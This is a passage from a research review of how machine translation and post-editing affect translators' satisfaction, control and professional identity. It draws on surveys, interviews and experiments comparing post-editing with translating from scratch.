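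Fulfilment also differed by type of client. *The Good Life?* (Lambert, Penet and Walker, 2026) used the same British survey as Penet and colleagues, with a slightly smaller group of 209. Freelancers who worked only for language service companies rated their fulfilment at 3.23 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.06 for those who worked only for direct clients. The gap is large, but the second group contained just 18 people. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges that probably contain the true averages, were 2.91 to 3.54 and 3.56 to 4.55, so they nearly overlap.

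Translators with only direct clients may differ in other ways. They may be better at business, work in fields such as law where clients will pay for care, or have kept their clients because they love the work and do it well. They may also post-edit less, since Sakamoto and colleagues found that translators with more direct clients were less willing to do it. This makes the benefits of having direct clients hard to separate from those of avoiding post-editing. The ITI survey recorded the shares of direct clients and post-editing for the same 381 people, so one analysis could estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant, but nobody appears to have published one.

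ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026) advises translators to cultivate direct clients, and tells language service companies that transparent rates and a say in how projects run will reduce turnover. Both suggestions are sensible, but the survey doesn't establish that either would work. The benefit of direct clients might disappear if all translators looked for them at once, and Sakamoto and colleagues report no comparison between companies with clear rates and companies without.

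### Post-editing on a salary

Salaried translators are a cleaner test of whether low rates explain the dislike of post-editing, because their pay does not fall when their company brings in MT. If low rates were the only cause, these translators should enjoy post-editing about as much as translating.

Between November 2021 and February 2022, *Beyond the assembly line* (Girletti, 2024) surveyed 85 linguists in the in-house language departments of 23 Swiss companies that used machine translation (MT). Each linguist rated the same statements for three tasks: translating without MT, revising a human translation and post-editing.

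| Statement about the task | Translating | Revising | Post-editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I enjoy it | 4.36 | 4.30 | 3.59 |
| It is stimulating | 4.49 | 3.71 | 3.20 |
| It is creative | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.22 |
| I make good use of my skills and knowledge | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.04 |
| I have control over the text's final quality | 4.28 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| I feel I am creating a new text | 3.82 | 2.70 | 3.04 |

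The linguists lost no money by post-editing, but they still rated it lowest for enjoyment, by about three-quarters of a point, so some of the dislike is for the task itself. Their average rating of 3.59 was above neutral, however, and more than half agreed that they enjoyed post-editing. The ITI freelancers' average rating for almost the same statement was 2.36.

Pay and conditions may not explain the whole difference between 3.59 and 2.36. All the Swiss linguists worked with MT, whereas a third of the freelancers did no post-editing. Girletti also defined post-editing broadly, as "working with MT", which includes glancing at a suggestion and ignoring it. Few of the Swiss departments used light post-editing, and most expected the usual quality, so their linguists did not have to leave in faults they had noticed.

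Linguists enjoyed revising a colleague's translation almost as much as translating, even though revising scored far lower on stimulation and creativity and gave them even less sense of creating a text than post-editing did. Control over the final quality can't explain this either, because revising and post-editing scored the same on it. However, revising and translating both scored high for using one's skills, while post-editing scored lower. The ITI survey is consistent with this, since job fit had the strongest negative link with post-editing there.

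Another possible reason is that a reviser helps a colleague and is often the senior of the two, while a post-editor cleans up software output. Identity theory would support this explanation. Girletti's statements can't distinguish between the two explanations, and each idea rests on a single statement, so small differences deserve little weight.

Girletti also found that linguists trained in post-editing enjoyed the work more, scoring 3.82 against 3.33 for those without training, a significant difference. The 17 who had post-edited in an earlier job scored 4.06, against 3.47 for the rest. Enjoyment correlated with higher ratings of the company's MT system (0.56), but linguists who like post-editing may judge the system more kindly. They may also be more likely to sign up for training.

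Only 14 of the 85 respondents could choose their tasks from day to day, and 48 could not. Those who could choose scored 3.71 for enjoying post-editing, against 3.41 for those who couldn't. With so few in the first group, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the survey was too small to settle whether choice affects enjoyment.

Low pay can also make post-editing duller. Girletti cites a 2020 survey by Álvarez-Vidal, Oliver and Badia in which freelancers rated translation at 83 out of 100 and post-editing at 56. They found post-editing tedious partly because the job only paid if they avoided extensive changes. A low rate gives post-editors a reason not to use their skill, so low pay and dull work are not separate causes of dissatisfaction. The salaried linguists' ratings on Girletti's five-point scale convert to a gap between translating and post-editing of about 19 points out of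 100, compared with 27 for the freelancers. The two scales are too different for a firm comparison, but the gaps suggest that freelance terms increase the dislike of post-editing without causing all of it.

### Control as the power to refuse

Translators in the United States describe their control quite differently from the ITI members. In an online survey in the first half of 2024, 50 full-time translators there with more than two years' experience reported high levels of control and autonomy over translation technology and moderate pressure to use it. They expected to have less control as AI spread, and they blamed the software for this less than they blamed people, including technology companies, language service companies, project managers and clients.

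Part of the difference comes from the questions. ITI members answered about their say over the working environment as a whole, while the Americans answered about their tools, which freelancers working at home can usually choose. Many of the Americans described autonomy as the ability to turn down work that came with tools they did not want, but only translators who can afford to lose the job have that control. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by the French translators' society in which 57% of respondents refused post-editing work because it was dull or badly paid. That figure does not show how many of the others would have liked to refuse.

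The American survey ended with five open questions about a future with AI, which drew 182 answers. The most common theme across all the answers was post-editing, which had been widespread for years before ChatGPT. It was followed by the quality of translations and the need to explain translators' work to clients and the public. Post-editing was not the top theme in any single question, however, and the ranking depended on how two researchers sorted the answers.

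Respondents most often named creativity and writing the first draft as the parts of the process they might lose control of. Some said that losing the first draft meant losing translation itself. Others wanted software that learned from their corrections or that they could switch off. Fifty volunteers are too few to represent American translators in general, and the number of questions may have put off people without strong views. Still, respondents feared losing the drafting that, according to Bainbridge's theory, will fade first, and they saw it as both a skill and the core of their job.

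### Who plans to leave, and who has already gone

Sixty-six per cent of the ITI respondents agreed that they would stay in translation for at least five years. Plans to stay correlated most strongly with career success, wellbeing and control at work. General enjoyment of work also correlated with plans to stay, but enjoyment of post-editing did not. Post-editing could still push people out indirectly by reducing their control at work. The survey found that post-editing correlated with lower control, and lower control with weaker plans to stay, but both correlations were modest, so any indirect effect may be very weak.

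The open answers were gloomier. Of the 212 people who wrote one, 30 were considering a change of career, 13 of them because of low rates or income and ten because of too little work. In all, 78 mentioned too little work. Many blamed AI for both the low pay and the lack of work. Since 29% of respondents were 60 or over, some of those who did not plan to stay in the profession for five years were presumably retiring.

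In November and December 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional order of translators. About 2,750 people received an invitation, 499 started the questionnaire and 175 finished it. Most respondents translated from English into French, and almost half had more than 20 years' experience. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translation towards post-editing.

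Their scale for feelings about AI separated "neutral" from "mixed", which most surveys combine. Of 307 respondents, 44% had mixed feelings and only 4% were neutral. Just over a quarter felt positive and just over a fifth negative. This casts some doubt on reading averages near 3 in the British surveys as indifference, since a translator with strong feelings both ways would probably choose the middle option.

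Of 197 respondents, 29.4% said they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 17.8% were undecided and 52.8% said they were not. Bowker and Rodrigues call this somewhat starker than the British result, but the two are hard to compare because the British survey asked about plans for five years without giving AI as a reason. More than 100 people also dropped out of the survey between the early question about feelings and the one about leaving. The 29.4% could therefore be too low or too high, depending on whether discouraged or contented respondents were more likely to drop out.

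The same survey asked whether AI had changed translators' willingness to supervise students on work placements. The question applied to only 48 people, of whom nearly half were no longer willing (13) or less willing (ten). Another 18 were as willing as before and seven were more willing. The sample is very small, but placements matter in Quebec because a degree must include one to count towards the title of certified translator. Bowker and Rodrigues point out that trainees used to learn on general, straightforward texts, which clients increasingly give to AI. If supervisors also withdraw, students could lose the people who would have corrected their translations as well as the easy texts. Lovett's prediction of a shortage of experts depends on such training being hard to get outside work, and these answers are some of the little direct evidence that it is getting harder to find.

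None of these surveys reached people who had already left the profession. A translator who has become a teacher has little reason to keep paying for membership of a translators' association. Penet and colleagues add that younger freelancers are less likely to join one, and they call for research on how many people leave and why. The people missing from the surveys were probably less satisfied than those who remain, so the averages are likely to overstate satisfaction. Low response rates may bias the results in the opposite direction. Fewer than one in five members answered in either Britain or Quebec, and people with a grievance have more reason to spend half an hour on a questionnaire.

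Departures could even raise average satisfaction over time. Suppose that seven translators out of ten rate their satisfaction at 4 and three rate it at 2, an average of 3.4. If the three unhappy ones leave and nothing else changes, the next survey will find an average of 4. Sakamoto and colleagues hope to repeat their survey regularly, and they would need to follow the same people, including those who leave, to avoid this error.

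### Content but out of practice

A survey of professional writers suggests that satisfaction does not always rise and fall with skill, so translators who report being satisfied may still be losing skills.

Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 full-time writing professionals in the United States, in fields such as marketing, publishing and education. They measured separately how much each writer saw AI as a collaborator and as a rival, because someone can hold both attitudes. They also asked about productivity, job satisfaction and whether writers had changed their work since AI arrived, for example by taking on different tasks or relying more on colleagues.

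Writers who saw AI more as a collaborator reported higher productivity and more satisfaction. Those who saw it more as a rival reported more effort to maintain their skills, but less satisfaction and more strain. Varanasi and colleagues interpret the pattern of effort among writers who saw AI purely as a collaborator as a risk of long-term skill loss. Writers who scored high on both attitudes reported high productivity and high effort on their skills, and were only somewhat less satisfied than those who saw AI purely as a collaborator.

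Varanasi and colleagues gave participants a list of 21 skills, such as finding a character's voice or persuading a client, and asked whether they now put more or less effort into developing each one than before they used AI. They did not test anyone's writing. They chose this measure partly because people may not notice their own decline, or may not admit to it. Reported effort is probably a better guide to skill loss than asking writers directly whether they have got worse, but a writer can put less effort into a well-learned skill and keep it, or work hard at a skill and still get worse.

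The survey also cannot show that seeing AI as a rival makes writers practise more, because writers who already took pride in their craft may be more likely to do both. The researchers deliberately recruited people with positive and with negative views of AI, so the averages do not describe writers in general.

If translators resemble these writers, those who most resent MT may be maintaining their drafting skills, while contented post-editors may be most at risk of losing theirs. Oettl and colleagues would expect the contented group to be building higher-level skills instead. None of the surveys of translators tested skill, so they cannot show which view is right.

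## Interviews and workplace studies of translators' professional identity

Questionnaires can show that translators enjoy post-editing less than translating, but they are a poor way to find out what translators miss. To learn this, researchers have used interviews and free-text answers, and one spent weeks watching translators at their desks. Translators mostly describe losing their view of the text as a whole and the pleasure of finding the words, and many resent having had no say in the change. They generally believe they have kept their judgement and their responsibility for the result, and a good number welcome the tools.

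### Complaints older than neural MT

LeBlanc (2014), in *Les mémoires de traduction et le rapport au texte*, reports on about 300 hours of fieldwork in three Canadian translation workplaces in early 2012, more than four years before Google moved to neural MT. The study combined 21 half-day observation sessions and interviews with 51 employed translators, who worked mostly from English into French on non-literary texts. Their employers had introduced translation memories between 2001 and 2008 and put nearly every text through them, partly to store more sentences.

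Most of the translators liked translation memory for its speed and consistency, and because it ended repetitive typing. Their main complaint was that it made them work one sentence at a time. One translator used to consider a whole paragraph or more at a time. Joining two English sentences into one French sentence, once routine, now took extra steps, and a few people avoided it because they feared misaligning the stored texts. An experienced reviser said each suggestion interrupted the flow of ideas, like a tap being closed.

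More than half of the translators mentioned early in the interview that texts were cut into segments, often before LeBlanc asked about it. The interview guide listed creativity, freedom of expression and "déqualification" (deskilling), so complaints on those subjects may have been partly prompted by the questions. LeBlanc also saw people work sentence by sentence in nearly every session, whatever the text or deadline, and five times saw this cause a problem, such as a misread context. Translators also misread contexts when working without a translation memory, and the study does not count how often.

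Translators' fear of losing skill dates back to at least 2000, when a warning quoted in LeBlanc's article said that people who translated sentences instead of texts might unlearn their trade. Translators told LeBlanc that translation memories encouraged passivity and dependence. One young translator admitted to sometimes translating half a sentence before reading the rest, which was not how university had taught it. Another beginner liked having the text split into segments because it made it easier to concentrate and harder to leave something out.

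Neural MT did not cause translators' complaints about fragments, but it has probably worsened their complaints about creativity, because it also fills the segments for which a translation memory has no match.

In a later chapter, published in 2017, LeBlanc concluded that the design of translation memories had unsettled translators less than the accompanying business practices, such as productivity requirements. *Technology adoption among Danish translators* (Flanagan, Dam Jensen and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2018 study that supports a similar conclusion. Patrick Cadwell, Sharon O'Brien and Carlos Teixeira ran focus groups at the European Commission's translation directorate and at Alpha CRC, a British language service company. Both groups liked MT for its speed, its help with terminology and the ideas it gave them, and both thought that using it well took skill. But everyone at the company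 described MT as inevitable and said that translators had to use it. The Commission's translators used it more often and found it more useful, and some took a real interest in improving it. The two groups may also have had different systems, languages and texts, so the company translators' less favourable view can't be attributed entirely to the obligation to use MT.

Rossi and Chevrot later found that acceptance of MT among the Commission's translators was related to how much control they felt they had, what people around them expected, how using MT affected their image, and how much they feared it. Professional identity thus affected the use of MT even among salaried staff with secure jobs.

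### From writing to correcting

Flanagan and colleagues sent their own questionnaire to members of the Danish association of certified translators in October 2023 and analysed 79 responses. About 39% of the members started it, roughly double the response rate in the British and Quebec surveys. Most respondents had 20 to 35 years' experience, and 95% were self-employed.

Several translators wrote that MT took away the part of the work they cared about. One said that it made their translations worse and sapped their motivation, which lay "in the creative part of the translation process". This translator did not expect to stay in the profession until retirement. Another kept MT switched off for fear of being influenced by its suggestions, much as LeBlanc's reviser had complained about translation memory. Many expected that in five years they would be correcting texts instead of writing them,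 and one called this "really boring".

The paper does not give how many respondents reported a loss of creative satisfaction or control. Some of the strongest remarks were predictions, and in 2023 many of these translators still did little post-editing. Only 9% used the machine translation function in their CAT tool for every job, and 46% never used it. When Flanagan and colleagues asked why translators avoided a tool, fewer than one in five mentioned fear of being replaced. Far more said that the tool did not suit their texts or that they worried about confidentiality.

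Chechelnitsky and colleagues, who interviewed 19 translators in January and February 2026, describe the change in terms of piece work. Translators used to be responsible for a whole text, but now a client or company gives them snippets of a nearly finished machine translation to "fix". They compare this to sewing one seam instead of making the garment. They argue that the word "fixing" lowers the value of the work because it implies that the machine has already done the translating.

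This interpretation is plausible and close to what Braverman would have predicted, but it rests at least as much on earlier research and a European industry survey as on the interviews. The interviews provide evidence of pressure. For example, one in-house translator described an employer who kept asking, in effect, whether the work could go much faster with AI.

Two interviewees used language models only on short pieces of text because they felt they had less control with longer ones. LeBlanc's translators had resented software that split up their texts, but these two chose to split theirs, so it seems to matter a great deal who makes that decision. Someone who has read the whole document and asks a chatbot about one awkward clause still has the whole document in mind.

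### Three profiles

Chechelnitsky and colleagues sort their interviewees into three profiles. Seven "Traditionals" had academic or similarly conventional training, rely on dictionaries and their own knowledge, and tend to deal directly with clients. Eight "Operationalists" have used every kind of tool but usually work for agencies or companies, which often restrict them to prescribed software. Four "Free Agents" came to translation from other fields, work for themselves and choose their own tools.

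The profiles help explain why the same tool can please one translator and demoralise another. A Traditional who translates Sanskrit and Prakrit finds language models better than dictionaries for definitions, and uses them when they help. Some Operationalists are allowed to use only their agency's CAT tool. Nine of the 19 used language models mainly to look things up rather than to translate, which gives up very little of the craft.

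Age may account for some of these differences. All eight Operationalists were between 25 and 34, whereas six of the seven Traditionals were 35 or older, including all four interviewees over 65. The freedom to refuse bad work might therefore come from having direct clients or from a long career that began before MT was good, and a sample of 19 people is too small to tell which.

Translators of every profile said they kept their responsibility. Their reasons depended on the type of text. Legal and medical translators cited consistency and literal accuracy, while a literary translator did not want Tolstoy to sound like Dickens. Several doubted that a program could weigh such demands against each other.

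### AI use, literacy and identity in a statistical model

Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI reliance undermine translators' roles and identities?*, tried to measure what makes AI threatening to translators. They mainly studied translators who had chosen to use generative AI, mostly general language models such as ChatGPT.

One study began by interviewing 41 translators in March and April 2025. They were recruited through LinkedIn and averaged ten years' experience; 39 were Chinese and two were British. Twenty-six reported little disturbance to their professional identity, ten felt it eroding, and five wanted to redefine it. Those who reported little disturbance had often post-edited before or used AI only for low-stakes jobs. The ten who felt their identity eroding included both beginners and people with more than 20 years in the profession. They thought AI's fluent drafts left less room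 for their skill and pride.

The interviewees also described themselves before and after adopting AI, and 21 changed their description. Some now called themselves "gatekeepers" or "word surgeons", while beginners more often chose labels such as "brick carriers" and "word babysitters". At least six of these 21 must have reported little disturbance, so a new role need not feel like a loss. Other people's opinions could hurt more. One client asked a translator to disclose any use of AI and then paid less, and a game translator's own creative work was mistaken for the machine's.

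The second stage was an online survey between April and June 2025. Mao and Zheng analysed answers from 268 of the 358 respondents after excluding 84 who did not use AI and a few others, though the exclusions they list would leave 266. Respondents rated how much they used AI for simple tasks, such as looking things up, and for complex ones, such as creative or evaluative work. They said whether AI mostly reduced their workload or added value to the translation, and whether it was more like an assistant, a collaborator or a mentor. They also rated their own AI literacy, defined as understanding the tools, using them well, judging their output and handling the ethical risks.

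Mao and Zheng measured harm to identity on three scales: job dissatisfaction, lack of recognition and loss of status. They then fitted a structural equation model, which represents the influences among factors as a diagram. Each coefficient is the change in one measure, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in another, with the other factors in that part of the diagram held constant.

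| When this is higher | this tends to differ | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI for complex tasks | Value that AI adds | 0.45 |
| Use of AI for simple tasks | Workload that AI takes over | 0.18 |
| Seeing AI as collaborator or mentor | Job dissatisfaction | 0.15 |
| AI literacy | Job dissatisfaction | −0.20 |
| AI literacy | Loss of status | −0.14 |
| Experience, combined with AI taking over workload | Loss of status | −0.22 |
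| Experience, combined with AI adding value | Loss of status | 0.19 |

In Mao and Zheng's account, translators who give AI complex tasks come to think that it adds real value, then see it as a colleague instead of an assistant, and so become less satisfied. This indirect effect is tiny. Using AI for complex tasks raises the tendency to see it as a collaborator by 0.08, which in turn raises dissatisfaction by 0.15, for a combined effect of 0.012, or about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The link between seeing AI as a colleague and dissatisfaction is also significant only at the lenient 10% level.

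The results for AI literacy are stronger. Translators who rated their AI literacy higher were less dissatisfied and felt less loss of status. Literacy also seemed to weaken the effect that handing complex tasks to AI had on all three identity scales, with coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17, although two of the three coefficients again passed only the lenient test.

In the model, the more experienced translators were, the less their sense of status suffered when AI took over more of the workload, and the more it suffered when AI added value. This fits identity-threat theory, which predicts that distress depends on which task the machine takes over. Although the article's title refers to translation competence, the model uses years of practice instead, and nobody tested how well the respondents translated.

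### Why the model does not establish cause

Like the ITI survey, this one collected its answers only once, so the model cannot show the direction of causation. Learning about AI may make translators happier, as Mao and Zheng suppose, but it seems just as likely that translators who enjoy AI spend more time learning about it, while unhappy ones don't try. Since respondents rated their own AI literacy, general self-confidence could also raise the literacy score and lower the dissatisfaction score.

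The questions also asked respondents to judge cause. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements such as "GenAI introduction undermines job satisfaction" instead of simply rating their satisfaction. Someone who was miserable because of a bad client could disagree, and someone who was content but hostile to AI might agree. The scale therefore probably measures opinions of AI as well as any harm from it.

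Mao and Zheng also found that dissatisfaction was highest among moderate users of AI and lower among heavy users. They interpret this as a change over time, with translators unhappy at first and then reconciled as they take on new roles. But they surveyed each person only once, so the moderate and heavy users were different people. Translators who disliked AI may never have become heavy users, or may have stopped using it, in which case they would have been among the 84 non-users excluded from the analysis.

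The whole model accounts for 8.5% of the differences in job dissatisfaction, 4.1% of those in recognition and 1.6% of those in status, so most of what makes translators feel diminished lies outside it. Mao and Zheng suggest that loss of status has more to do with clients' attitudes and the profession's long-standing low standing than with AI use. Pay also seems to matter, since about half of their interviewees reported falling rates, tighter deadlines and less work. The study is useful mainly for its interviews and for the contrast between workload and value, which needs a better test. It gives weak support to the advice that translators can protect their identity by taking courses in AI.

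### Translators who make post-editing their own

Giustini, Muszyński and Pulignano (2026), in *You Sneak the Human Back in*, provide the strongest evidence that translators' experience of automation is not only one of loss. They interviewed 110 professionally trained translators across Europe, far more than Chechelnitsky and colleagues or Mao and Zheng. They agree that automatic translation encourages companies to treat creativity as a means to speed, but translators in their study pushed back. Some worked closely with clients to fit a text to its readers, or used the machine's suggestions while keeping authorship. Others developed their approach with fellow professionals. Some treated post-editing, which many colleagues look down on, as a chance to interpret the text and exercise creative control.

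The Italian post-editor in *DivEMT* who threw out most of Google's bad draft was translating, even if the job was called post-editing. A post-editor who has the time can do the same with a correct but lifeless sentence. Whether this is good news depends on the terms of the work, since "sneaking" the human back in suggests that the buyer has not asked for the extra care and may not be paying for it.

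Some translators in other studies feel no need to push back against automation. A Danish respondent found MT "simply faster than starting from scratch", and another said that technology made the day easier, although it also pushed down prices. Three experienced translators told Mao and Zheng that AI made up for their biases, moods and gaps in knowledge, and so made them more professional. Identity-threat theory allows for enthusiasm as a way of coping, but some of these translators may simply have a tool that suits their work.

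### Choice, text, client and experience

Contented and unhappy users probably differ most clearly in whether they chose the tool. Flanagan and colleagues cite Michael Farrell's 2022 survey of 446 professional translators, which found experienced translators less likely to accept post-editing jobs but just as likely to use MT in their own work. About 70% of all respondents used MT, and fewer than a fifth of those users mainly did conventional post-editing. Most treated it as a dictionary, a source of ideas or one more suggestion in their CAT tool. A dislike of machines would not explain why experienced translators are less willing to take post-editing jobs but still use MT themselves.

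The type of text also matters. A Danish translator could use MT output for standard privacy notices almost unchanged, while an Arabic translator of religious texts told Chechelnitsky and colleagues that ChatGPT was bland and sometimes inaccurate. Someone who mostly translates privacy notices loses less by starting from a machine draft, and may benefit. But text type can't explain everything, because LeBlanc's translators also handled general and administrative material and still disliked losing the view of the whole text.

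Clients often decide whether translators have any choice in how they work. Agencies sent one Danish respondent machine drafts to correct, while the respondent's direct clients expected no use of MT at all. The Danes with direct clients also tended to be more confident about adapting. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas, 2026) describes a small study of subtitlers who worked directly with film-makers and could negotiate both their solutions and their rates. These subtitlers had a very positive outlook, though they worked in an unusually privileged part of the market.

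Experienced translators have a sense of craft to lose, and the results in Mao and Zheng's model suggest that they mind most when a machine encroaches on it. Beginners have less to lose, but they are also less able to refuse the machine, and more of them described themselves in belittling terms. The long-established translators in these studies also tend to have their own clients, more demanding texts and the freedom to choose their tools, so comparing them with young agency translators cannot separate the effects of these advantages.

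Interviews can show that some translators find meaning in post-editing, and how, but not what share of them do. Larger samples of volunteers would not solve this. Like the surveys, the interviews also miss people who have left the profession.

Following the same people over time helps with some of this. Nikolić and colleagues cite a study by Pidchamook, who interviewed a dozen Thai subtitlers every six months between 2017 and 2019, while their industry was adopting MT. The subtitlers said that MT made their work easier, as did better software and more feedback. But their rates fell as MT came in, and some experienced subtitlers left. A single round of interviews at the end would probably have missed those who left. Still, MT and the lower rates arrived together, and the subtitlers controlled neither. To separate the effect of MT from that of the terms of work, a researcher would have to decide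 who works with a machine draft and on what terms.

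## Experiments on post-editing and on motivation when working with AI

In most experiments on post-editing, the same translators work on some texts with machine output and others without it, for the same pay, so falling rates and bad clients can't explain a difference between the two conditions. But the sessions are short, and the translators know they are being recorded.

### Matched texts and rotated tasks

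Translators remember texts they have already translated, so each one needs several texts of similar difficulty. *Human-centered, augmented machine translation* (Briva-Iglesias, 2025) used 13 English legal contracts of 1,022 to 1,195 words and checked them with two formulas. The Flesch–Kincaid formula uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs, and the type–token ratio divides the number of different words by the total. The contracts' Flesch–Kincaid scores still ranged from 20 to 33, and neither formula detects whether a clause has a standard Spanish equivalent. Researchers therefore also rotate the tasks. One translator gets text A with a machine-translated draft and text B without, another gets the reverse, and the order varies so that practice and tiredness don't always favour the same way of working.

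Software logs every keystroke, but researchers must decide which pauses count as working time. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, recorded "think time", the time between a translator entering a sentence and making the first edit. Some think times were so long that the translator must have been doing something else, so they capped them at ten seconds a word, and they warn that the choice of filter has a significant effect on the results. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, discarded pauses longer than five minutes. In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) counted everything from opening a text to saving it, including time spent looking things up elsewhere. If a translator spent six minutes in a medical dictionary, the five-minute rule would discard those minutes, while the last method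 would count them. Post-editing may reduce how much research translators do, so the filter can hide part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

Other translators then grade the finished texts, usually for accuracy and fluency. Some researchers also plant serious errors in the machine drafts, such as a missing "not", and count how many the post-editors fix. Participants rate the experience right after each task.

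### Usually faster, often as good

Daems and colleagues (2017) had students and professionals translate some newspaper articles from scratch and post-edit others, and recorded their keystrokes and eye movements. Post-editing was faster, and the quality was about the same. Later experiments with banking and software texts also found average gains in speed, though some translators gained nothing. The results are worse for creative texts. Post-editing has slowed literary translators down, and post-edited subtitles for television series were of lower quality than subtitles translated without a machine draft.

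A better machine draft does not reliably save post-editors more time. Zouhar and colleagues used 13 machine translation systems of varying quality to translate 99 English segments into Czech. The segments came from news articles, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation. Fifteen professionals post-edited the drafts, with a finished human translation and some untranslated English mixed in, and 17 others reviewed the results. Post-editors changed less when the system was better, but the time they took had no such simple relation to quality. With older statistical systems, each extra point on BLEU, a common score for how closely a machine's output matches a human translation, had saved about 3–4% of post-editing time. With neural systems, BLEU no longer predicted the time reliably.

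A likely reason is that post-editors have to read and judge a sentence even if they leave it alone. They also changed the human translation, although less than the machine drafts, so some of their edits probably reflected taste rather than errors. A company that pays less for a job because the draft needed few corrections may be underpaying the translator for time spent checking it.

Most of the 2025 and 2026 experiments compare one kind of post-editing with another and do not include translation from scratch. They show which tools work better for post-editing, but they provide less evidence of how much time current systems save over unaided translation. The older results remain the main evidence on that question.

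### Drafts and creativity

*Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) compared three versions of a Kurt Vonnegut short story in both Catalan and Dutch. Professional translators produced one version unaided and another by post-editing, and the third was the raw output of a neural system trained on literary texts.

Following a common definition in psychology, they treated a translation as creative if it was both new and acceptable. They marked the passages in the story that call for invention, such as metaphors and wordplay. Reviewers noted whether each translation of these passages was literal or departed from the English, and counted errors. A version's score rose with the share of marked passages where the translator had departed from the English, and fell with the number of errors relative to the text's length. Without the deduction for errors, a translator could score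 well with inventive but incorrect translations.

All the reviewers scored the unaided translations highest, the post-edited ones next and the raw machine output last. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral concluded that the draft constrains the translator, and their reviewers often thought the post-edited version unfit to publish. The Italian sentences about waterways in *DivEMT* show how this can happen. One translator corrected the draft's one wrong verb but kept its phrase "un buon tema" (a good theme). Because that phrase contained no error, nothing prompted the translator to look for something like the unaided translator's "excellent starting point".

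A single story and a few translators can't show how large the loss is in general, and language models now write more idiomatic drafts than that system did. Better drafts might raise the scores of post-edited versions while leaving translators even less to invent. Readers would benefit, but translators who see invention as the point of the job would not.

### A tool that follows the translator

A tool that lets the translator lead might feel better to use, if the fixed draft is part of the problem. In interactive post-editing, the software proposes the next word or words, and the translator accepts them with a keystroke or types something else. If the translator types something else, the software revises the rest of its suggestion to fit. Someone who reached "un buon tema" and typed "su cui" would see the wrong verb "fondare" disappear, perhaps replaced by "basare". In traditional post-editing,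 the wrong verb would stay until the translator deleted it.

Interactive post-editing dates from the 1990s, and the early tools, whose history Briva-Iglesias reviews, were slow. Users of TransType, an early system, worked up to 35% more slowly than when typing unaided, yet believed they were faster. In a 2009 comparison, traditional post-editing was 39% faster than interactive post-editing, but participants were more satisfied with the interactive tool. People seem to like working interactively even when it takes longer.

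Briva-Iglesias, O'Brien and Cowan compared traditional and interactive post-editing of modern machine translation in *The impact of traditional and interactive post-editing on Machine Translation User Experience* (2023). They hired 15 English–Spanish translators with one to five years' full-time experience, including some in law, and paid them €20 an hour. The translators worked from home on legal contracts in Lilt, a commercial tool whose interactive feature can be switched off. After 20 minutes' practice, each post-edited two contracts in each mode over two days. All had done traditional post-editing before, but none had used the interactive mode.

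The translators rated how the work felt on the User Experience Questionnaire, which has 26 seven-point scales between opposites such as "annoying–enjoyable" and "slow–fast". Scores run from −3 to +3, and the questionnaire's designers treat anything between −0.8 and +0.8 as neutral. The translators rated interactive post-editing significantly higher. According to the article's abstract, they also worked faster with it, but Briva-Iglesias (2024) reports in *Fostering human-centered, augmented machine translation* that the difference in speed was slight and not statistically significant. Quality did not differ significantly either.

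Two days is too short to tell whether the translators liked the tool or only its novelty, so for the 2025 article Briva-Iglesias had 11 translators work for two weeks. They did one 45-minute interactive session every working day, plus a traditional session on days 1, 6 and 10. Lilt provided an academic licence.

| Measure | Traditional | Interactive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience, day 1 (−3 to +3) | 0.72 | 1.22 |
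| Experience, day 6 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Experience, day 10 | 0.79 | 1.63 |
| Words per hour, average | 1,359 | 1,579 |
| Fluency (out of 4) | 3.87 | 3.89 |
| Accuracy of meaning (out of 4) | 3.74 | 3.76 |

The preference did not fade, and the gap was wider on the last day than on the first, although the change could be due to chance. Interactive post-editing was also about 16% faster on average over the three days when translators used both methods. The two methods started at about the same speed, but interactive speed rose from 1,317 words an hour in the first session to nearly 1,800 by the end, while traditional speed stayed flat. Translators had ten interactive sessions and only three traditional ones, but growing used to Lilt or to contracts would have raised both speeds, so the gain probably comes from learning to work interactively.

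The quality scores hardly differ. The difference in fluency is statistically significant but only 0.02 points, and the raw machine output had already scored 3.65 in an earlier check.

Briva-Iglesias attributes the preference for interactive post-editing to a greater sense of control. That is plausible, and Hackman and Oldham's model would predict it, since autonomy is one of their five features of a satisfying job. But the experiment doesn't isolate control, because interactive post-editing also involves more writing, which translators might enjoy regardless of how much control they had. Speed is a less likely explanation, because translators' ratings of the experience did not correlate significantly with how fast they worked.

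Six of the 11 translators had taken part in the first experiment and accepted an invitation to return, so the sample may lean towards people who enjoyed the first experiment. The results also do not support the article's description of traditional post-editing as consistently dissatisfying, since these translators rated it as neutral or very nearly so on the questionnaire. They were early in their careers, used to post-editing and paid by the hour, which may explain why their ratings were milder than the opinions in the surveys.

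### How translating from scratch compares

Neither experiment included translation from scratch, but another did. Its participants were 12 freelance video game translators working from English into French, German, Italian or Spanish. Each spent a day on three documents of 820 to 850 words from a mobile game. They translated one without machine translation, post-edited another in full, and translated the third with machine suggestions at the side of the screen, which they could use or ignore.

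On the same questionnaire, translating from scratch scored positively on 23 of the 26 word pairs. One exception was "usual–leading edge", on which it scored negatively. It did very well even though newness raises the score, which should favor an interactive tool over an old craft.

Ratings of post-editing differed by machine translation system. Half the translators received output from a general system and rated full post-editing negatively on 20 of the 26 pairs. The others used a system adapted to earlier translations of the same game, and their ratings were mostly neutral. Both groups gave better average ratings when they could choose whether to use the suggestions. With only six people in each group, the difference between systems may reflect more negative translators having been assigned to the general one. The ranking of the tasks is more reliable because every translator did all three.

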